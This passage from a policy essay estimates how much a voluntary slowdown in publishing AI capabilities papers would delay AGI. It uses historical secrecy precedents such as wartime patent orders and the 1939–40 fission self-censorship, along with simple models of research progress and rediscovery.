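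Christiano also argues that faster progress now can slow progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, they would leave an overhang of easy improvements, which he calls "dry tinder". Finding those improvements early would avoid a sudden jump later. He guesses that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, slower progress later would offset half a day of that, and he considers anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable.

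He also guesses that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, for much the same reasons that Stein-Perlman gives for valuing crunch time. On his central guesses, the world loses one day now and regains half a day later, which is worth one day now, so the net effect is zero. If it regained 0.9 days, the net gain would be equivalent to 0.8 days now. If it regained nothing, it would lose the full day. This is why he was ambivalent about speeding up agents and advised against doing it deliberately, but still strongly favoured publishing evaluations.

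He imagines that humanity had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, using many more, much worse computers. He thinks this would have made the world safer, because further progress would have required even more spending and labour, which would have been hard to find and easier to regulate.

Some people expect the opposite, that faster progress now builds momentum and leads to faster progress later. Christiano disagrees, but he admits the question isn't simple. The momentum argument has become stronger since he wrote, because laboratories now use their models to do AI research, so a better model today can help build the next one sooner. His argument about agents has also become weaker, because he expected the later slowdown to offset the most early progress in neglected areas, and agents are no longer neglected.

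His argument about easy improvements only weakly supports publishing the cost-cutting method, since he thought it applied more strongly to agents than to cheaper training or better hardware. His case for publishing evaluations has held up better. Officials still know less than engineers about what the newest models can do, and officials are the people most likely to act on a clear warning. Someone could support a strict rule against publishing training methods and, without contradiction, want every laboratory to publish its test results.

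### What other fields lost when knowledge stopped spreading

Economists have measured how secrecy, exclusive rights and lost contact between researchers affected research in other fields. They usually treat the lost research as a harm, but for someone who wants to slow AI, it is evidence that withholding slows research.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications for technologies from radar to synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed such an invention risked up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies what happened to these inventions and the companies behind them. It excludes the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

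Gross relied on differences in how long patents had been secret, because officials had picked out the most important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been skewed. The government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, in November 1945, when an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. He measured how likely later patents were to cite each secret patent, relative to other patents of the same type and year, and tested whether longer secrecy made citation less likely.

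He found no significant effect of longer secrecy on later citations for secret patents as a whole. But the effect was clear for inventors who had no research contract with the government's wartime science agency. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself probably caused the difference.

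The agency's contractors showed no detectable loss. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention with reliable people who needed it, especially military suppliers, and this sharing may have kept follow-on work going. They also had the government as a customer, which may be part of the explanation.

The loss of follow-on work was also temporary. Secrecy delayed patents on applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. Three or four years after filing, fewer inventors were building on the long-secret patents, but the difference then faded. Secrecy apparently set inventors back a few years without a permanent loss of knowledge, which is close to the ideal result for someone who wants to buy time by slowing AI.

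Secrecy also seems to have worked while it lasted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books only after 1945. Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, listed almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues.

The effect on companies lasted much longer, until at least 1960. Those with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and small companies without government contracts were affected most. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, though Gross thinks this is less likely because large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. The finding also modestly supports the reasoning behind compulsory model sharing, since companies seem to leave a field when they can't profit from their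 discoveries. But a wartime inventor often couldn't sell the invention at all, while a laboratory that shared its model with rivals could still sell it to everyone else.

The Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in 1947, so Gross's figures leave out citations in earlier patents. He got similar results by tracking new words in patent titles, but from a much smaller sample.

### The collapse of international science after 1914

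The First World War cut many scientists off from research in enemy countries, and the separation continued afterwards because scientists on the winning side boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. According to a VoxEU column on the work, it is normally hard to tell whether reading leading research makes people more productive, because good scientists tend to cite other good scientists anyway. The war interrupted access for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's ideas.

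Afterwards, scientists who had depended on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, which suggests that technology suffered as well as basic science. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as among those who relied on the top 3%.

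If AI research works similarly, withholding a few outstanding papers could achieve much of the slowdown, and extending the rule to every capabilities paper would mostly add drawbacks. But somebody would have to recognise those outstanding papers before release, when nobody has cited them yet. The war also ended cooperation between scientists, not just their access to papers, so the loss of letters, visits and conferences could account for part of the decline.

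### Celera's genes and earlier patent publication

Around 2000, the private company Celera raced a public project to sequence the human genome. Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first until the public project sequenced them too, up to two years later. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later work on these genes with work on genes that had always been public. Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%, and the effect persisted after the rights ended.

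The public project did what a rival laboratory does when it rediscovers a withheld method. The harm continued after that, apparently because some researchers who had begun working on other genes didn't come back. This suggests that withholding an AI method for a year could have effects beyond that year, even if somebody else published it in the meantime. An advocate of delay would welcome this for a training method, but it would be a serious loss for a safety technique. However, Williams measured the effect of exclusive rights, and complete secrecy might have had a larger effect.

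Economists have also studied what happens when inventors disclose sooner. Gross cites a group of studies that found positive effects on patenting, citations and licensing, including work by Hegde and colleagues on policy changes that sped up patent publication. Sceptical legal scholars reply that much of the information in patents is available elsewhere, and that patent lawyers have an incentive to reveal as little as possible. The same doubt applies to AI papers, since a company can leave out the details that make a method work.

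### How far these results apply to AI

All of these cases suggest that people do less follow-on research when they can't freely use earlier work. But each differs from a voluntary slowdown in AI publication.

| Case | What changed | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime secrecy orders, Gross | Inventors had to keep quiet and couldn't get a patent | A laboratory that withholds a paper can still use the method and sell the resulting model |
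| Collapse of international science, Iaria and colleagues | Scientists lost contact with foreign colleagues and their newest work | AI researchers change employers and talk at parties, so ideas spread without papers |
| Celera's genes, Williams | Researchers couldn't freely use particular genes | A gene has no substitute, but developers can often save computing power in some other way |
| Earlier patent publication, Hegde and colleagues | Inventors could read applications sooner | A patent protects its owner after publication, but a laboratory that publishes a method usually gets no such protection |

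The first three differences suggest that withholding AI papers would reduce follow-on work by less than these studies found. The wartime orders also carried criminal penalties, whereas a voluntary norm would depend on each lab's cooperation.

Computing power makes the comparison harder still. If withholding papers reduced work on better methods by 25%, overall AI progress would slow by less than 25%, because developers would keep buying chips. Economists who count citations would measure the full drop in research but not the added computing power.

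A leading laboratory has the computing power to find its own version of a withheld method through experiments, as with the 30% saving, while a university group usually has to wait. In the wartime evidence, too, large companies suffered relatively little from secrecy. A general publication slowdown might therefore hold back university safety researchers more than the rival laboratories it is meant to slow.

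Sharing withheld papers privately with safety groups could reduce this harm, as permission to share may have reduced it for the wartime contractors. But many of these groups would also need computing power to use what they read.

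## How much delay withheld papers could cause

A six-month embargo on capabilities papers would probably delay AGI by a few weeks. Permanent withholding could delay it by several months, but only if laboratories failed to rediscover much of the withheld research. Both estimates come from a simple calculation in which some inputs are guesses.

### A simple calculation

Assume that AGI arrives when the leading laboratories reach a certain amount of effective computing power, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. Suppose physical computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective computing power grows fifteenfold. Natural logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

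- c = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 is the yearly progress from computing power.
- a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 is the yearly progress from better methods.

Together they come to about 2.71 per year. Let p be the share of a that the leading laboratories get from other groups' new papers. Nobody has measured p, so the 0.3 used here is an assumption.

Under an embargo of d months, the laboratories still buy chips and make their own discoveries, but whatever they learn from other groups' papers reaches them d months late. They are always missing d months of progress from papers, and they make up for it at their overall rate of progress:

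delay in months = p·a·d / (c + a)

A six-month embargo therefore causes a delay of 0.3 × 1.10 × 6 / 2.71 ≈ 0.7 months, or about three weeks. That is half of Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model, though that decision directly affects only one laboratory.

The embargo delays AGI once, by three weeks, whether AGI was three years away or ten. Keeping the embargo in place for longer preserves that delay but doesn't add to it. If the embargo collapsed, the laboratories would immediately make up the three weeks. The methods released from even a one-year embargo would raise effective computing power by only about 39%, which equals six weeks of ordinary progress.

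Now suppose other groups never release their papers. The laboratories rediscover a fraction r of the withheld methods at about the time they would have read them, and never find the rest. Progress then slows to

c + a − p·a·(1 − r).

If AGI was three years away, it now arrives about 2.3 months later when r is 0.5, and 5.0 months later when r is 0. The delay grows with the time remaining, so if AGI was six years away, both figures double.

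The value of r is also an assumption. The table shows how the delay in months varies with r and p if AGI is 36 months away. The embargo column assumes that nobody rediscovers a method during the six months.

| Share of progress in methods that comes from papers (p) | Six-month embargo | Permanent withholding, 90% rediscovered | Permanent withholding, half rediscovered | Permanent withholding, none rediscovered |
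|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 11.6 |

Rediscovery takes time. If rivals found every withheld method six months after it would have been published, withholding papers forever would have the same effect as a six-month embargo. So the time rivals need to rediscover methods matters as much as the fraction they eventually find.

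If a laboratory withholds one paper and a rival finds the method a year later, the rival gets the full saving from then on, so AGI is delayed only if it would otherwise have arrived within that year. But a policy of withholding papers causes a lasting delay, because laboratories keep hiding new methods while rivals find the old ones.

Withholding papers may lengthen the leaders' lead by about as much as it delays AGI. Suppose the leading laboratories get 30% of their progress in methods from papers, and the laboratories behind them get 60%. If other groups withheld their papers permanently and laboratories rediscovered half the methods, the leaders would lose 2.3 months over three years and the followers 5.0. The lead would therefore grow by 2.7 months, which is a lot in such a close race. Wasil and colleagues similarly expect publication policies to have little effect on when AGI arrives,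 and care more about weakening the race.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each method as independent, but researchers build on one another's ideas. Someone who never reads a paper can't write the follow-up, so losses could compound. If these losses cut progress in methods by 25%, total progress would slow by about 10%, and AGI would be about 40 months away instead of 36. A 25% cut is within the range that Williams found for research on Celera's genes.

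Rediscovering methods that others have withheld also takes up chips and researchers' time. If the leading laboratories spent a tenth of their research effort on this, the 2.3-month delay would grow to about 3.5 months.

The calculation also holds the growth of computing power fixed, but an impressive paper can attract investors, who then pay for chips. If less publicity reduced the growth of computing power from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, AGI would arrive about 1.5 months later, twice the delay from the six-month embargo. A laboratory that hid its methods but kept advertising its results would not produce this delay. But secrecy could also speed up spending, since it makes discoveries more profitable to their owners. If computing power then grew 5.5-fold a year, AGI would arrive about 1.2 months sooner, which would cancel half of the 2.3-month delay.

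### How fast methods improve

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023. The paper started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. It assumed that a given size and a given amount of text both become more effective at a steady rate each year, and estimated that rate from the data on those models. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

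The threefold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Its author, who worked on the original estimate, calls one critic's argument that true growth could be as much as nine times slower "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He admits that the estimate wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. A publication slowdown would make that assumption even less accurate by widening the differences between laboratories.

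*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then compares models within families of Meta's Llama, which differ in size but share a training recipe. This shows how much capability rises with computing power alone. The paper attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods and data.

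On average, multiplying computing power by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. Frontier models also gained 0.297 units a year that computing power could not explain. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But this factor varied from 4 to 20 across the three Llama families, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

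MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly later developers reach an existing level of capability with less computing power. For each level, the author drew a line through the first models to reach it and the later models that did so with less computing power. The computing power needed to reach the same level fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the lines.

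The individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which is a bad sign for the method. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author removed both and still got 16-fold or 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim but still thought the method was unreliable. Newer models may also score higher on benchmarks partly because developers train them for those tests.

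Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower already knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which the leader doesn't have. MIRI's figure therefore helps estimate how long a lead might last, but it probably overstates the value of a that determines when the leaders reach AGI.

Epoch AI's author guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike the threefold estimate, his guess includes post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The table shows what each estimate implies for a six-month embargo, with p held at 0.3 and computing power growing fivefold a year.

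| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from a six-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 0.7 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models' scores on many tests | 6× | 0.9 months |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess, including post-training | 10× | 1.1 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.1 to 1.3 months |

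Estimates of how fast methods improve differ twentyfold, but the delays they imply differ by less than a factor of two. However fast methods improve, the delay can't exceed p × d, which is 1.8 months here, because each month that papers are late adds at most 0.3 months to the delay. The share of progress that comes from papers affects the delay much more, and researchers know far less about it.

### How much progress comes from papers

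Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the methods behind past gains. They trained small language models without newer components, such as better optimizers, and measured how much more computing power these models needed to do equally well. Most components saved less than half the computing power.

The components' gains also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. One argument for a blanket slowdown is that small papers add up to something much larger. This result weakens that argument, because the gains do add up, but to less than the separate results suggest.

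Two larger changes accounted for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The first replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers. The second was a better way of dividing computing power between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model. The researchers estimate that by 2023 the switch to transformers had improved efficiency 352-fold and Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold. All the methods together improved it 3,360-fold, and these two made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

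Google published the transformer paper in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper in 2022. Most of this progress therefore came to OpenAI from other companies' papers, while for Google it came from inside the company. As a result, p can be close to one for one laboratory and close to zero for its rival.

This does not show that most important methods get published. The researchers could include only methods they knew about, mostly from published papers, and they acknowledge that some innovations may be less widely known. Still, we can roughly limit the share of progress that came from secret methods up to 2023. The standard estimate of total gains from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If secret methods accounted for all of that gap, they would make up about 19% of progress on a logarithmic scale. The gap could also come from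 better data or errors in either estimate.

If p were still 0.8, a six-month embargo would delay AGI by about 1.9 months, and withholding papers permanently would delay it by 7.0 months if half the methods were rediscovered. But p is probably much lower now that the leading laboratories publish so much less.

Methods published years ago also keep producing gains. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. So part of the apparent yearly progress in methods may come from running the 2017 transformer design on more chips. That design is already public, so publishing less now can't withhold it, which is another reason to choose a low value for p.

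This finding depends on extrapolating results across about five orders of magnitude in computing power, as Epoch AI points out. The largest transformers in the study had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also left out newer methods for training models to reason.

Much of the improvement may come from data rather than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in public datasets since 2019. Better data seemed to explain most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. An embargo on papers would not slow the progress that comes from this spending, and it would miss the large public datasets unless it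 covered them explicitly.

Some papers therefore improve methods far more than others. At fifteenfold growth a year, a method that doubles efficiency is worth about three months of progress, while one that raises it 352-fold is worth about 26 months. Almost all the benefit of withholding would come from catching the rare methods with very large gains before release. That is hard, because the largest gains may look modest in small experiments. A review board could easily approve the release of a method as important as the transformer. For the same reason, a rival that found the method might test it on a small model and give up on it.

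*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only when a laboratory has enough computing power to exploit them. Late papers would then cause no delay while laboratories were short of chips, but a six-month embargo would cause the full 1.8 months of delay while they were short of methods. The estimate of 0.7 months falls between the two.

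### How quickly others would have found GPT-3

The most useful evidence on rediscovery is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of nine models for Rethink Priorities. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. Meta did not complete OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, until May 2022.

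Those delays followed publication, so they show how long developers took to use a method they could read about. Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and its earlier scaling research secret, another group would have either built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the underlying scaling laws about six months later. His 90% interval was 1 to 18 months.

If rivals found every withheld method that late, permanent withholding would delay AGI by about 0.7 months, the same as a six-month embargo. Across Cottier's interval, the delay would range from 0.1 to 2.2 months. Cottier's estimate is one researcher's judgment about one famous discovery, so it can't show how quickly rivals would find a typical method, but very few other direct estimates exist.

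Cottier found that the main obstacle for most developers was paying for computing power, followed by hiring people who could train such large models. He estimated that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Papers had already made most of the necessary ideas public by then, so the finding doesn't show that developers could have managed without those papers.

DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the money, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't know how useful it would be or that making it larger would reliably improve it. Cottier concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up similar projects. A laboratory that announced an equally surprising result but withheld its training details would still give its strongest rivals the insight they most needed.

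OpenAI and DeepMind have delayed some papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to limit access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. He concludes that anyone trying to limit dangerous progress should focus most on computing power, but also put some effort into protecting datasets and ideas.

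The study has become less representative of the frontier. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered for the models he studied. He also expected his conclusions about how models spread to change for later models, as he wrote in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. The same analysis finds that an open model from Meta had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

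Four months is only a rough measure of how long rediscovery took. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released a product, so the secret lasted longer than four months. DeepSeek may also have started similar work before September. Every competitor learned from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, and Epoch AI suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on outputs from other models.

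The case still shows that a company may gain little by withholding a method if it sells the result. DeepSeek then published its own account of the training, so laboratories that had made no progress on the problem could read how to do it.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, and an earlier estimate was three months. These lags are short given how little most closed developers disclose.

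Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then be seven or eight. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

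Open developers also seem to have learned to train efficiently. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 the previous August. Kimi's developer used an estimated one-eleventh or so of the computing power, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If the figures are roughly right, hiding methods did not stop a laboratory with fewer chips from reaching a similar level within six months. However, the estimate for Kimi excludes any computing power that went into a stronger model whose outputs its developer may have used.

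The four-month lag doesn't show how long methods stay hidden, because a follower may have found a different method or bought better data, or may know exactly what the leader does but lack the chips to copy it. The lag does make it unlikely that secrecy at the leading companies has kept others years behind. It is little help in judging whether the leaders themselves are all moving more slowly because they can't read one another's work.

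### Staff, theft and copied outputs

Competitors can also learn a withheld method by hiring people who know it, without having to rediscover it. Suppose 50 people know a method and one in ten of them moves to a competitor each year. On average, the first one leaves after about two and a half months. Former employees may keep the secret, and those who don't may face legal penalties, but even a general hint about which approach failed could save a new employer months of experiments. Many researchers have left DeepMind for Anthropic and OpenAI, so an embargo on papers could achieve much less secrecy than its strictness suggests.

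Theft could reveal more than a paper would, because a laboratory's code contains details that papers usually omit. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends better protection against the theft of weights. There is no reliable public count of how often rivals steal weights or methods, so any estimate of r that includes theft is mostly a guess.

Competitors can also copy capabilities by distillation (training on another model's outputs). Epoch AI describes an early example in which a smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the original. IFP wants the American government to help companies stop rivals from doing this without permission. An embargo on papers would not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only access to the model.

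Distillation helps a follower get close to the leader cheaply, but it gives the leader no new capabilities. It could therefore cancel most of the lead gained by withholding papers while preserving much of the delay to AGI. Staff who move between the leading laboratories reduce both the lead and the delay, because they bring methods that their new employers can use at the frontier.

### When AI systems do much of the research

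AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and laboratories want them to do all of it. IFP cites an experiment by Anthropic in which AI models improved the result on an open AI safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The effect on overall progress is unclear so far. Anthropic's measurements suggested faster growth in capabilities, but independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

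If automation made only the leading laboratories more productive, papers would matter less to them. Suppose their own discoveries came five times as fast while other groups' papers continued at the old rate. With the original figures, the share of progress in methods that comes from papers would fall from 30% to about 8%. A six-month embargo would then delay AGI by about ten days instead of three weeks, though those days would come during crunch time, when Stein-Perlman and Christiano think time is worth more.

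If every group became five times as productive and kept publishing, papers would still supply 30% of progress in methods, but six months of papers would contain far more useful ideas. The embargo would then delay AGI by about 1.4 months, provided nobody rediscovered the methods sooner. But universities are unlikely to keep up, because automated research requires a lot of computing power and access to the best models.

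Automated researchers might also get more out of papers. Today a laboratory can't try every method it reads about, and its engineers may need a month to implement one. A large group of AI agents could test hundreds of published ideas at once, including many that people had overlooked. An embargo would then withhold more from a leading laboratory than it would now. This would raise p again, especially early in automation, when AI systems can run experiments well but still have trouble choosing which ones to run.

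Those same agents could also make rediscovery much easier. Once a laboratory learned that a rival had cut its training costs, it could have agents look for the cause in parallel. Suppose every group was five times as productive but laboratories rediscovered each other's methods in one month instead of six. Permanent withholding would then delay AGI by only about 0.2 months. Hiding a method would cause little delay unless finding it took a lot of resources.

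Some methods would probably take a long time to rediscover. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Laboratories may also miss methods that work only at large scale. AI agents can write the code for a test in minutes, but running the test may still occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Methods that need such tests would stay secret longest, mostly from laboratories that couldn't afford to run them.

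A shortage of computing power could also limit how much automation speeds up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if better algorithms help only at large scale, even a sudden leap in their quality won't produce unlimited gains until laboratories have enough computing power for training. Epoch AI's author thinks such limits will probably be strong but can't rule out a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving their own methods. The leading laboratory could then find more in a few weeks than other groups had published in a year, so withholding those groups' papers would hardly slow it down.

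## Whether a norm of withholding can hold

A publication slowdown can delay AGI only if researchers keep to it. The closest precedent for a voluntary slowdown in AI is physicists' attempt to withhold research on nuclear fission, which failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940.

### Szilard's campaign in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit other atoms. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from a patent.

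Those who doubted Szilard had good reasons. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard's patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had yet observed, and that no experiment supported his speculations. People who ask for secrecy early enough for it to matter often can't yet show that the danger is real.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Europe had discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi, who thought a bomb unlikely, took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to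 mean preparing for one.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention the subject. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Their group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay publication. Once he heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released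 per fission.

Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that a bomb was feasible. By early April, the French were the main group that had not agreed.

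Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, but his team also had practical objections. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. If others published first, the French might lose funding for their nuclear power work. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with making the French discovery first, so the secret already seemed to be out. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

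In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia group then gave up withholding and published too. According to Weart, the French paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The American system of 1940

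After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun by withholding his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably be built. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, backed Szilard this time, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

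In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on making neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They hadn't noticed the connection with fission. Asking authors to judge their own papers would not have stopped this letter, because the danger was clear only to someone who also knew of Turner's unpublished prediction.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better system through the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee read them by post, released the harmless ones, and shared the rest with a limited number of researchers. He promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research,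 with no government involvement.

The secrecy may have hurt Germany's reactor research. Later in 1940, German scientists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was much too high. They gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. With Fermi's figure, they could have noticed the mistake. The figure could also have helped Britain, which likewise dismissed carbon.

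Weart claims only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway mentions other problems with Germany's programme, including a fragmented scientific community and the physicist Werner Heisenberg's poor grasp of how much material a bomb needed. Secrecy probably denied Germany a chance to correct an important error, but it is hard to argue that it prevented a German bomb.

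The journals kept their promise to the authors. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes two papers on the discovery of plutonium that reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and were published in April 1946. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the five-year wait did not deprive them of credit.

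### What the silence revealed

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for recent work on fission and found none. According to Linda Hall Library, he concluded that Germany, Britain and America must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme. Outsiders had other clues too, since TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

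Flerov's deduction was sound, but it may not have influenced Stalin much. Holloway says that by October 1941 Soviet spies had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the head of intelligence suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, some of it about German work.

Soviet physicists had also made progress on their own. Two of them used a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. So one published paper helped a foreign programme, even though many others stayed secret.

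An AI company's silence reveals less, because everyone already knows it is trying to build stronger models, and its products show how well it is doing. But if a company that regularly published on a training method suddenly stopped, rivals might guess that the method had started to work. A general slowdown would hide this clue better than case-by-case review, because the company would fall silent on every capabilities topic at once.

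### Which conditions AI shares

The physicists succeeded in 1940 under unusually good conditions, and AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Fission, 1939–1940 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few groups | Only two groups were running the key neutron experiment in early 1939 | A few companies can afford the largest training runs, but thousands of groups can test smaller ideas |
| A shared enemy | Most of the physicists feared Nazi Germany | Companies compete with one another, and so do America and China |
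| Gatekeepers | Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office | Authors can post preprints themselves |
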